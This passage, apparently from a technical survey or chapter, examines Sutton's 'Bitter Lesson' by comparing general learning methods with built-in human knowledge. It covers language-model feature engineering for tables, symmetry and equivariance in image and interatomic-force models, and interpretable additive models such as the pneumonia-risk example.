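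Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" cites chess, Go, speech and vision to support its claim that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Because Sutton chose only cases where general methods won, his examples can't show how often this happens. In a reply to the essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen points to factoring whole numbers, where better algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than faster computers.

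Nielsen also disputes the chess example. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second, which fits Sutton's account. But it evaluated positions with roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn blocking the file could capture an enemy pawn. This feature was critically important in the second game of the match. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero had no such features and learned by itself to play better than any human. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers.

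His main complaint is that Sutton describes what works "ultimately" without saying when. The crossover formula in the previous section shows why the timing matters, though it concerns data rather than computation. The general method may need more data than anyone can collect before it performs better.

### Knowledge in the data

Progress in language models has come with huge increases in computation, which seems to support Sutton strongly. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that this progress also depends on scaling up human knowledge. Sutton's essay covers the knowledge that researchers build into their methods, but not the knowledge that other people put into the training data. A Go program can generate any number of equally informative games, but people have to write texts,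 and the quality of a text depends on why its author wrote it. Rogers accepts that models can produce more examples of a format, such as a summary, but says they cannot generate the facts to put in it. She also compares the current practice of selecting training data to raise particular benchmark scores with the old practice of writing language rules by hand.

Sutton made a similar point in a September 2025 podcast interview, which Rogers quotes. He called language models "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" as well as a way of using massive computation. He left open whether they would run out of human data and lose to systems that learn from experience.

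Rogers's argument refutes the broader reading of *The Bitter Lesson*, that computation makes human knowledge unnecessary. But it does not support hand-designed features, because ImageNet's labels also came from people, and the network still learned better features from them than engineers had designed. The comparison with games also fits some uses of language models better than others. Where a computer can check an answer in under a second, as in much of mathematics and programming, a model can learn from its own attempts much as AlphaGo Zero did. Rozanov and colleagues count about 5 million checkable problems in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a language model built for reasoning.

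### Replies from science and engineering

Scientists often know exact facts about their subject that they can build into a model. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that some problems, such as lattice field theory, are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become tractable once people build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that Sutton's lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. He gave protein folding as one example of combining knowledge with learning. The journalist Reed Albergotti takes the opposite view of biology in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (2026), arguing that biologists are now learning the same lesson as AI researchers. These are opinions rather than measurements, and they differ partly because "built-in knowledge" can mean either an exact symmetry or a biologist's hunch.

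Rozanov and colleagues base their objection on the time it takes to check an answer. If each check takes an hour, a million checks in sequence would take 114 years. With $k$ checks running in parallel, a time budget $B$ and a duration $\tau$ per check, a program can test $M = kB/\tau$ candidates. If each has a chance $p$ of being good enough, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^M$$

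When $p$ is 1%, success is almost certain with a thousand checks, but the chance is only 26% with 30. If expert advice raised $p$ to 5%, the chance of success with 30 checks would be 79%.

They tested this idea on 100 tasks in which a language model writes a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. In the baseline, the model received the results of each attempt and tried again. In the guided version, they divided the goal into stages (compiling, running, giving correct results, running fast) and added expert advice for whichever stage had failed. The share of correct kernels rose from 21% to 33% for gpt-oss-120b and from 9% to 20% for DeepSeek V3.1. In most cases, speed did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

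A control experiment gives Sutton some support. With the advice, the share of correct kernels rose from 2% to 12% for the general model Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only from 22% to 23% for its sister model, which was trained on more code. More training data helped more than the experts' advice and made that advice almost redundant. The researchers take this as a sign that guidance matters most when data are scarce. The experiment doesn't directly test their hypothesis about slow feedback, because they did not vary the checking time. They also gave the advice in prompts to models that were already trained, so it was not guidance in the sense used here.

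### Designed features in tables of records

The columns of a table are already features that someone thought worth recording. A lender's "late payments" column can summarise years of account history, whereas a pixel records only the colour at one point in an image. Tables also tend to be small, which gives a network less data to learn from.

New columns can contain two kinds of material. The debt-to-income ratio re-expresses columns that the table already has. The unemployment rate in the borrower's district in the month of the loan adds outside information. If $x$ is the existing record, $g(x)$ a feature computed from it and $z$ an outside fact, then

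$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, g(x))] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, z)] \le \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)]$$

where each side is the average uncertainty about the outcome $y$ that remains even for a perfect model. The ratio cannot reduce this uncertainty, but it can help a limited model, or one with little data, get closer to the best possible predictions. The unemployment rate may improve the best possible predictions themselves.

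*Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) introduced CAAFE, a method that uses a language model to design features. The prompt contains a description of the dataset, the column names and types, the share of missing values and ten sample rows. The language model writes code for a new column and a comment explaining why the column should be useful. The program adds the column, retrains a predictor and keeps the column only if the average of two accuracy measures improves on validation data. CAAFE repeats this process ten times.

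The main predictor was TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. It takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the outcomes of other rows without further training. With features from GPT-4, its mean AUC over 14 datasets rose from 0.798 to 0.822, and 11 datasets improved. Most of this gain came from one game, as the per-dataset results show when grouped:

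| Datasets | AUC without new features | AUC with GPT-4's features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.6989 | 0.9536 | 0.2547 |
| Balance scale | 0.8444 | 0.8820 | 0.0376 |
| Eight other older datasets (mean) | 0.8414 | 0.8441 | 0.0027 |
| Four newer Kaggle datasets (mean) | 0.7246 | 0.7284 | 0.0038 |

Tic-tac-toe accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. The table lists the contents of the nine squares at the end of a game, and the task is to predict whether X won. In one run, GPT-4 used the rules in the description to write a feature that counts completed lines from the nine columns. Hollmann and colleagues had cut the training set, to 71 rows in the example they print, because TabPFN made perfect predictions with the full data. The feature therefore reduced the amount of data TabPFN needed but did not supply anything it could not learn. On a dataset of German loans,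 the gain was 0.0008.

The experiment includes the Kaggle datasets because GPT-4 might have seen the older ones in training. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that researchers have found such contamination in four of eight widely used tabular benchmarks. Performance improved on all four Kaggle datasets, but only slightly.

### Later tests with stronger learners

In *LATTEArena*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 24 configurations of the language-model approach on 16 datasets, chosen to be hard enough for new features to matter. They searched for features using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, then tested the features with AutoGluon, a system that trains and combines several kinds of model. On the smaller classification datasets, the configurations changed the random forest's test accuracy by an average of between −0.06 and 0.86 percentage points. For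 AutoGluon, the average change was between −0.73 and 0.13 points, and 14 of the 22 configurations reported for these datasets lowered its accuracy. Autofeat, an older program that combines columns without a language model, raised the random forest's accuracy by 0.72 points and AutoGluon's by 0.31.

Part of the problem is that trying many features on a small validation set selects some that fit it by chance. One configuration gained 3.55 points on the validation data it used to choose features. On test data, it gained 0.73 points with the same random forest and lost 0.32 with AutoGluon. The gap between validation and test gains mostly disappeared on datasets of more than 100,000 rows.

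One of those large datasets shows how much depends on the learner. Each of its million rows lists five playing cards, and the task is to name the poker hand. The random forest scored 74% without new features, and the best sets of language-model features raised this by about 26 points, to nearly 100%. The same features did almost nothing for AutoGluon, which must already have been close to the ceiling, presumably because it had learned the hands from the raw cards. (Hao and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the reasoning model o4-mini found features with higher validation gains, so current language models may do better.)

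If stronger learners can find such patterns themselves, re-expressed columns should become less useful as learners improve. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, tested this on successive versions of TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. The models became much more capable over that period. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the first TabPFN handled about a thousand rows of clean numerical data, and the third handles up to a million. Wu and colleagues used 13 datasets of about 750 to 1,540 rows. On each dataset, they tried up to 26 standard changes to the inputs, including logarithms, bins and combinations of columns. They trained and tested each model with and without each change on the same 30 splits of the data.

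The typical change gave no improvement in any version of TabPFN. The best change for each dataset, chosen after seeing the test results, had a median gain of 1.21 points of F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) for the first version and 0.25 for the third. On datasets with numerical outcomes, the best reduction in error fell from 2.06% for the second version to 0.19% for the third. These gains are overstated, because picking the best of many noisy results favours those inflated by chance.

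Wu and colleagues also gave the models extra rows from related datasets, such as a later survey of maternal health in Bangladesh, after filtering out rows that did not suit the task. This still improved predictions, although they could try it on only three datasets because the others had no suitable match. The result agrees with the distinction between re-expressed and outside information. The newer models could derive the logarithm of a column from the data they already had, but the extra rows added information that was not in that data.

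Other results suggest that designed features may still help. Wu and colleagues note that TabPrep, a 2026 method for generating combinations of columns, improved TabPFN-2.5 as part of a larger process of tuning and averaging models. In *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), the choice of feature generator made little difference on most of the datasets tested with TabPFN. On one dataset, six generators, some using language models, all led to scores between 80.2 and 80.9. These experiments tested automatic generators and standard recipes, not features designed for a particular table by a loan officer or a doctor, who might know outside facts worth adding.

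Hand-designed features can also help people understand a model, even if they don't make it more accurate, because each has a name and a formula. In an example from Hollmann and colleagues, this exposed a prejudice. They made up a dataset for predicting from a first name whether someone was a doctor or a nurse, and showed GPT-4 a sample in which all the doctors had typically male names. GPT-4 proposed a feature for names ending in "a", with a comment that such names might be more common among women and that there might be a gender bias in the two professions. A reviewer could read that comment and reject the feature before training, whereas a network that learned the same pattern from the letters would provide no such comment.

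## Symmetry and locality built into the architecture

Engineers have largely stopped designing features for photographs, but the convolutional networks that replaced those features still contain assumptions that people chose. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a first layer that computes 64 values at every pixel position has 3.2 million outputs. If each output had its own weight for every number in the photograph, the layer would need about 480 billion weights.

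Convolution is based on the assumption of locality, which is that an early layer only needs to compare nearby pixels. If each output depends only on the 3-by-3 square of pixels around it, each output needs 27 weights (nine pixels with three colours each), and the whole layer needs about 87 million. Convolution also uses the same weights at every position, on the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears. The layer then needs only 64 sets of 27 weights, or 1,728 in total.

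Sharing weights also gives the layer a symmetry. For a single row of pixels $x$ and a filter with weights $w$, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_k w_k \, x_{i+k}$$

If the picture moves $s$ pixels to the right, the value that was at position $i-s$ is now at position $i$, so the new output at $i$ equals the old output at $i-s$. The output has moved by $s$ pixels as well. This is equivariance again, here for shifts instead of rotations. For a function $f$ and every transformation $g$ in a group, the rule is

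$$f(gx) = g f(x)$$

On the left, $g$ transforms the input, and on the right it transforms the output, possibly in a different way. For example, rotating a molecule changes the positions of its atoms and the directions of the forces on them. If the output should not change, the rule becomes $f(gx) = f(x)$, which is called invariance.

Ordinary convolution does not build in rotational symmetry, because a filter that responds to horizontal edges misses vertical ones. In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling extended convolution to quarter-turns by applying each filter in four orientations. The main alternative to building in a symmetry is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples so that a model learns the symmetry from data.

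### Convolution against transformers for photographs

A transformer makes weaker assumptions about images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google (2020) cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turned each square into a list of numbers. Every layer updates each square's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, using weights computed from the squares' contents. Opposite corners can therefore affect each other in the first layer, but the network has to learn which squares are neighbours.

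When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, these vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks of comparable size. The researchers then pretrained the largest vision transformer on 303 million photographs from a Google collection before adapting it to ImageNet. It classified 88.55% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 87.54% for a leading convolutional network pretrained on the same data, and its pretraining took only about a quarter as much computation.

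That result seemed to fit Sutton's argument, but a later one complicated it. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion photographs, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's specialised chips. Their best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet, in line with published results for vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing. With more data, convolution was no longer an advantage, but it had not become a handicap. If locality and shared weights were badly wrong for photographs, the convolutional networks should have stopped improving at a higher error than the transformers.

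### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its last stage, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. The module calculates each body's movements relative to its own orientation, so rotating the whole protein rotates the prediction with it. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced this module with one that starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step. The new module works on raw coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry, so DeepMind trained it on randomly rotated copies of the training structures.

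*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaFold 3 as a case where researchers found no benefit in equivariant architectures. DeepMind's own account is more cautious. The team replaced AlphaFold 2's equivariant structure module after noticing that simplifying it reduced accuracy only modestly. The old module also treated amino acids as rigid units, which was awkward to extend to the DNA and drug molecules that AlphaFold 3 had to handle. Most of AlphaFold 3's computation happens before the new module, on sequences and on relations between pairs of molecular units, neither of which changes when a protein rotates. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without equivariance in its final stage, but DeepMind changed too much else at the same time to tell how much equivariance helps.

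### Four architectures for predicting atomic forces

Models of the forces between atoms provide a better test, because the symmetry is exact and several groups have compared architectures with and without it. Chemists can calculate the energy $V$ of an arrangement of atoms from quantum mechanics, but the cost typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. A network trained on such calculations can approximate the results much faster. The force on atom $j$, at position $\mathbf{r}_j$, is the direction and rate at which moving the atom would lower the energy:

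$$\mathbf{f}_j = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial \mathbf{r}_j}$$

Rotating the whole molecule leaves the energy unchanged and rotates every force.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four architectures on 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. All four build in locality by repeatedly updating a list of numbers for each atom using messages from nearby atoms. They differ in how they handle geometry. The table gives the exponent relating each architecture's error to the amount of computation, and two quantities derived from it.

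| Architecture | Geometric information it uses | Compute exponent | Error multiplied by, for 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw arrows between atoms | 0.142 | 0.72 | 130 times |
| EGNN | Lengths, plus arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.67 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.56 | 15 times |
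| eSEN | Finer directional patterns that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 0.40 | 5.6 times |

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the ratio of the unconstrained network's error to eSEN's by about 1.8. At very small budgets, however, the fitted curves put GemNet-OC ahead of eSEN. The exponents also rose in broadly the same way when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in GPU hours. This matters because equivariant networks often use GPUs less efficiently than their operation counts suggest.

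Exact symmetry cannot explain all of these large differences. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation by design, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. EGNN's exponent is much closer to the unconstrained network's than to eSEN's. Within eSEN, allowing more detailed directional patterns raised the exponent further, although the symmetry stayed the same. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also note that rotation removes only three of a molecule's many dimensions, too few to explain such a large change in the exponent. Much of the gain probably comes from another architectural choice, which is to give the network a richer description of each atom's surroundings.

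### Unconstrained models that match or beat equivariant ones

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, using a model called PET. For each atom, PET runs a transformer over the links to the atom's neighbours. Its architecture does not enforce rotational symmetry, so they trained it on rotated and mirrored copies of the atomic structures.

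They first trained a version with 730 million parameters on three large collections of crystals and entered it in Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for identifying stable materials. PET had an F1 score of 0.924, and eSEN had 0.925. PET's error in predicting how well crystals conduct heat was 0.119, against 0.170 for eSEN and 0.125 for the next-best model, NequIP. These scores come from averaging PET's predictions over a grid of rotations, the kind of symmetry averaging described earlier. Without this averaging, the heat-conduction error stayed at 0.119, but the error in the shapes of optimised crystals rose from 0.060 to 0.070.

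Their test on SPICE, a dataset of small molecules and fragments of proteins, is more informative because it includes two sizes of each model. The small eSEN had lower force errors than the small PET on six of seven groups of molecules. The large PET had lower force errors than the large eSEN on five of the seven groups and lower energy errors on all seven. PET, the unconstrained architecture, gained more from scaling up, whereas the unconstrained architecture in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment gained least.

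Brehmer and colleagues' third result comes from a different task, predicting where rigid objects colliding under gravity will be at the next moment. They simulated the collisions and trained both an ordinary transformer and one with built-in symmetry under rotations, shifts and reflections.

One series of experiments fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network did much better when examples were scarce, but augmentation removed this advantage if the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of passes through the data. Another series used practically unlimited data and varied the computation from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. Augmentation made no difference in this series because every example was already new, and the equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary one's at every amount of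 computation.

The fitted exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping confidence intervals. If these values were exact, the ordinary transformer would catch up at around $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. The data are more consistent with equal exponents and a smaller constant for the equivariant network.

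### Learning the symmetry through a penalty

People can also leave the architecture free and add a term to the training loss for violating the symmetry. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, did this with an ordinary transformer. If $f(x)$ is the transformer's internal representation of molecule $x$, their penalty is

$$\lVert f(gx) - T(g, f(x)) \rVert^2$$

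where $g$ is a random rotation and $T$ is a small network that learns how a rotation should change the representation. The penalty is small if the transformer represents a rotated molecule in a way that $T$ can predict from the original.

They compared it with plain augmentation after five passes through four million molecules. The figures are average force errors, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre).

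| Model size | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 180 | 147 |
| 85 million parameters | 368 | 74 |
| 302 million parameters | 485 | 58 |

The penalty helped greatly, but the augmented models got worse as they grew, which suggests that five passes were too few to train them properly. After 80 passes, the largest model with the penalty had a force error of 14.7, compared with 6.8 to 13.0 for the equivariant models. For these longer runs, Elhag and colleagues also added features based on the distances between atoms, which do not change under rotation, so some of the symmetry came from the features.

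Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found less benefit from the penalty when they counted the compute it uses. They trained their unconstrained network with an added loss on five rotated copies of each molecule, so each training step took about six times as much compute. The compute exponent did not change, but according to their formula, the extra compute per step raises the error at a given compute budget by nearly 30%. Elhag and colleagues compared models after the same number of examples, even though their penalty processes each molecule a second time in rotated form. That difference explains part of the conflict between the results, but not why their augmented models became worse with size.

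Some evidence suggests that penalties for breaking symmetry can produce internal representations similar to those of equivariant networks. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models by checking whether they placed the same molecules or materials close together in their internal representations. One version of Orb V3 has no built-in rotational symmetry but was trained with a light penalty for breaking it, and its representations closely resembled those of equivariant models. The representations of another version, trained without the penalty, resembled them only weakly. Edamadaka and colleagues credit the penalty, but the two versions also differ in whether they calculate forces from the energy or predict them directly, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

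### Why the force studies disagree

Architecture probably explains much of the disagreement. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network got worse as they added layers, while their equivariant networks kept improving up to about 12 to 16 layers. They left out ordinary transformers because training became unstable at larger sizes. PET avoids both problems with a more modern transformer that works on one neighbourhood at a time. Its success shows that the exponent of 0.142 belongs to one unconstrained design, and a better design might have a higher exponent. Brehmer and colleagues compared the best-matched pair, since both networks were transformers, and found that symmetry gave a constant advantage instead of a growing one. However, their task involved colliding objects, so the result may not carry over to atoms.

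Training length also matters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on each molecule once, whereas PET trained on SPICE for 300 passes, three times as many as eSEN's developers reported. Bigi and colleagues accept that unconstrained models need more passes because they have to learn the symmetry as well as the chemistry. They estimate that PET and eSEN needed about the same total computation, since PET is faster, but they inferred this from running speeds because nobody had published eSEN's training time.

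Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained their own baseline for longer, making 100 passes over 1% of the data. Without augmentation it eventually overfitted, and with augmentation it returned to an exponent of about 0.14. The gap between it and eSEN kept growing. A weak baseline is therefore a better explanation than a short training run, though both may contribute, because a better architecture could make more use of the extra passes.

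The studies' compute budgets are hard to compare. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh increased the size of each network until it filled the memory of a single 40-gigabyte processor, so their curves may not extend to models as large as PET. Edamadaka and colleagues list an eSEN model trained on the same three collections of crystals at about 30 million parameters, compared with PET's 730 million. But parameter counts are a poor measure of compute here, because Bigi and colleagues put many of PET's parameters in the part that processes whole atoms. That part takes little compute, since a structure has 30 to 50 times as many links as atoms. Operation counts are also unreliable, since two networks with the same nominal count could differ tenfold in training time in Brehmer and colleagues' experiments.

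The choice of metric explains less. Matbench Discovery tests whether models correctly predict that a material is stable, and the best models all score so highly that a real difference in force error might not show. But on SPICE, Bigi and colleagues measured errors in energies and forces directly, much as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did, and the large PET still had lower errors on most groups.

To settle the matter, someone would need to train PET and eSEN on the same molecules with widely varying amounts of compute and fit a scaling law to each. Bigi and colleagues did not fit scaling laws, so there is no exponent for PET to compare with 0.403. The claim that architectural symmetry matters more as models grow rests largely on one comparison with a weak unconstrained network. The evidence that symmetry saves computation at a fixed scale is stronger, but PET's results suggest that a fast unconstrained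 architecture can make up for lacking that saving.

### Which symmetries a model can learn from data

PET leaves out only some of the known symmetries. It treats identical atoms as interchangeable and gives the same result when the whole structure shifts. To explain the choice, Bigi and colleagues roughly estimate how many transformed copies of a structure would be needed to cover a symmetry at a resolution of about 0.1 ångströms. They assume that moving an atom that far changes the energy noticeably.

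For rotation, they consider an atom 4 ångströms from the centre of a neighbourhood. Rotating the neighbourhood moves this atom over a sphere, and dividing the sphere's area into squares with sides of 0.1 ångströms gives

$$\frac{4\pi \times 4^2}{0.1^2} \approx 20{,}000$$

The estimates for four symmetries differ enormously.

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a central point | 2 |
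| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts of a crystal with a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | $30! \approx 2.7 \times 10^{32}$ |

Atoms can be listed in too many orders for a model to learn from examples that the order doesn't matter, so almost every architecture builds this symmetry in, usually by summing the contributions of neighbouring atoms. Symmetry under shifts in position is also impractical to learn, and a model that had learned it would still fail outside the range of coordinates in its training data. Networks typically avoid this by using only the positions of atoms relative to their neighbours.

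The rotation estimate is probably too low as a count of orientations. It covers the places where one distant atom can end up, but a structure can also turn around the line from its centre to that atom. Counting those turns at the same resolution multiplies the total by about 250, to around five million. PET needed far fewer copies in practice, since it was trained for 300 passes and so used each SPICE molecule in at most 300 orientations. A large dataset already contains similar neighbourhoods facing different ways, and a network can apply what it learns from one to another. The calculation is therefore more useful for ranking symmetries than for planning a training run. Under any version of it, there are still too many possible atom orderings to cover with copies.

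Learned symmetry is also only approximate, which can change a result qualitatively. At low temperatures, titanium is unstable in a body-centred cubic arrangement. The arrangement is perfectly symmetrical, so an equivariant model calculates zero force on every atom and leaves the crystal as it is. PET's small errors produce small forces, which push the crystal into a more stable arrangement. Bigi and colleagues suggest this may even help someone looking for stable materials. But it can cause errors in software that classifies crystals by their symmetry. When Bigi and colleagues used PET to optimise 256,963 crystals, only 70% kept their original symmetry at the software's default tolerance of 0.01 ångströms, though 88% did at 0.1.

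### Forces that do not conserve energy

Conservation of energy is harder to learn from transformed copies of the training data. If a model calculates forces from the slope of the energy it predicts, moving the atoms around a closed loop always returns the energy to its starting value. Some models predict the forces directly, which makes them two to three times as fast. But the forces are then not guaranteed to match any energy, so a simulated molecule can heat up or cool down for no physical reason.

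Whether forces conserve energy depends on how each force component changes with each coordinate. For 30 atoms, these rates of change form a table with 90 rows and 90 columns, and the 8,010 entries off the diagonal must match in pairs. A model can't learn this condition from a simple set of transformed examples, and checking it during training takes too much computation. A model that predicts forces directly has to learn it from similar structures in the data.

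Bigi and colleagues warn that a model that predicts forces directly can do well on test data and still fail in use. On one set of crystals that overlapped with the training data, an early version of PET with direct forces had an error of 11.9 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, against 13.5 for the version that derived forces from energy. But its error in calculating how strongly materials resist shearing was 23.0 gigapascals, against 8.7 for the other version. The final models showed a similar pattern for heat conduction, with an error of 0.197 for the direct version and 0.119 for the other.

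They therefore recommend using direct forces mainly for pretraining, then training further with forces derived from the energy, which is how they trained the PET model in the Matbench comparison. They call their models unconstrained, but the version that rivals eSEN conserves energy by construction and has locality and the symmetries under reordering and shifts built in. Their results support removing rotation from the built-in symmetries, but not removing all of them.

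### When built-in symmetry becomes too expensive

Exact equivariance can also introduce errors if engineers simplify it to save computation. Equivariant networks describe an atom's surroundings with patterns of increasing angular detail, numbered by order. Order 0 is a plain number, order 1 is an arrow, and higher orders vary more finely with direction. In the simplest method, the computation required grows with the sixth power of the highest order, so networks rarely go beyond order 4.

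Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, tested the effect of this cutoff by using networks to predict electronic quantities of up to order 6 in gold crystals with slightly displaced atoms. The surroundings of each gold atom are so symmetrical that, in the undisturbed crystal, the patterns of orders 1 to 3 vanish. Because the displacements are small, a network that stops at order 3 still has almost no information from which to predict.

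MACE, an equivariant model, was fitted to one structure of 64 atoms and tested on 99 others. It generalised well for quantities whose order was no higher than its cutoff. It could fit some higher-order quantities by multiplying simpler patterns together, but its predictions for new structures were often no better than predicting zero. Beyond a certain order, it could not fit them at all. A more complete equivariant network succeeded even at a small size, so the cutoff caused the failures, not the symmetry.

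PET has no such cutoff, because it does not sort its internal numbers by order. When Abbott and colleagues increased its size, both its overall error and its deviation from exact symmetry fell. It matched or improved on published models for several properties, including those that determine how molecules absorb infrared light, and it ran at lower cost. (Abbott and colleagues belong to the laboratory that develops PET.)

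### Tuning an architecture to a kind of text

Language has no known exact symmetry comparable to rotation. An architecture can still suit some kinds of text better than others, and engineers can adjust it by changing the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its weighted sum. A common one sets negative sums to zero. Engineers normally use the same curve whatever the subject.

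Teney and colleagues, whose tailored transformers learned four-digit addition faster than standard ones, also trained more than 6,000 language models with 40 to 120 million parameters. Activation functions tuned to a domain helped on all seven datasets, which is good evidence that the standard functions are not the best choice for every kind of text, at least in small models. However, as in the addition experiment, an optimisation procedure found the tuned functions, so they do not come from anyone's knowledge of the text.

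## Models restricted to a form that people can read

Building in a symmetry does not make a network readable, so people who want an interpretable model restrict how its features may combine. A weighted sum is a strict restriction. In a credit model, it makes every extra late payment add the same amount to a borrower's score. Real risks seldom behave that way, since the first late payment may matter a lot and the tenth hardly at all.

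### A sum of curves

Generalised additive models, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, replace each weight with a curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which is zero when $p$ is one half. The curve $f_i$ gives the contribution of feature $i$ at each of its values. Suppose $\beta_0$ is −2, which alone gives a risk of 12%. If an applicant's late payments add 0.9, her debt adds 0.4 and her income subtracts 0.3, the total is −1, which gives a risk of 27%. A loan officer can see from these numbers that the late payments raised her risk most.

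In a pure sum of curves, a given debt adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the borrower's income. Modellers can relax this by adding a few pairwise terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$, which they draw as coloured maps. They have to be selective, because 46 features form 1,035 pairs.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, is the best-known modern version. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it fits the curves. The software fits a small decision tree to the errors of the current predictions, using only income, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. It does the same for debt with the errors that remain, then for late payments, and cycles through the features repeatedly. Since each tree uses one feature, all the income trees add up to a single stepped curve. The small fractions matter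 when two features overlap, because otherwise the model would attribute their shared effect entirely to whichever feature came first.

The software also searches for pairs of features that reduce the remaining error and fits terms for the best ones. It repeats the whole procedure on different subsamples of the data and averages the resulting curves, which smooths out some of the noise. To make a prediction, it looks up each feature's contribution in a table and adds them up.

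### Forcing a curve to rise or fall

Even an averaged curve can have dips due to chance. Suppose the contributions for four bands of debt, each with the same number of borrowers, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the lender knows that risk should not fall as debt rises, it can replace the curve with the closest one that never falls. This gives the middle two bands their average, so the contributions become 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The lender can also impose the rule during training by rejecting trees that break it.

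The boosted credit models described earlier use the same kind of constraint, but it is easier to check in an additive model. Without pairwise terms, the debt curve shows the whole effect of debt for every applicant. If the model includes a pairwise term for debt and income, the lender has to check the curve and that term together. In a constrained boosted model, the shape of the rise can differ between applicants, and nobody can draw all the shapes.

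### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. However, a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have denied these patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it could have learned this pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

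Rich Caruana, who had worked on that project, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to the records of 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, the weighted-sum model. The terms for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk. Clinicians could see these terms and set them to zero or redraw them without changing the rest of the model. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because the terms for related conditions could absorb part of the pattern.

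Testing accuracy on held-out patients could not have exposed this fault, because the held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Removing the term would probably make the model look slightly worse on such a test. It is also an incomplete repair, because the model then gives a patient with asthma the same risk as an otherwise identical patient without it, and the true risk without prompt treatment may be higher. The clinicians noticed the problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have missed an equally misleading curve for a blood test they had no firm expectations about.

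### Rule lists and point scores

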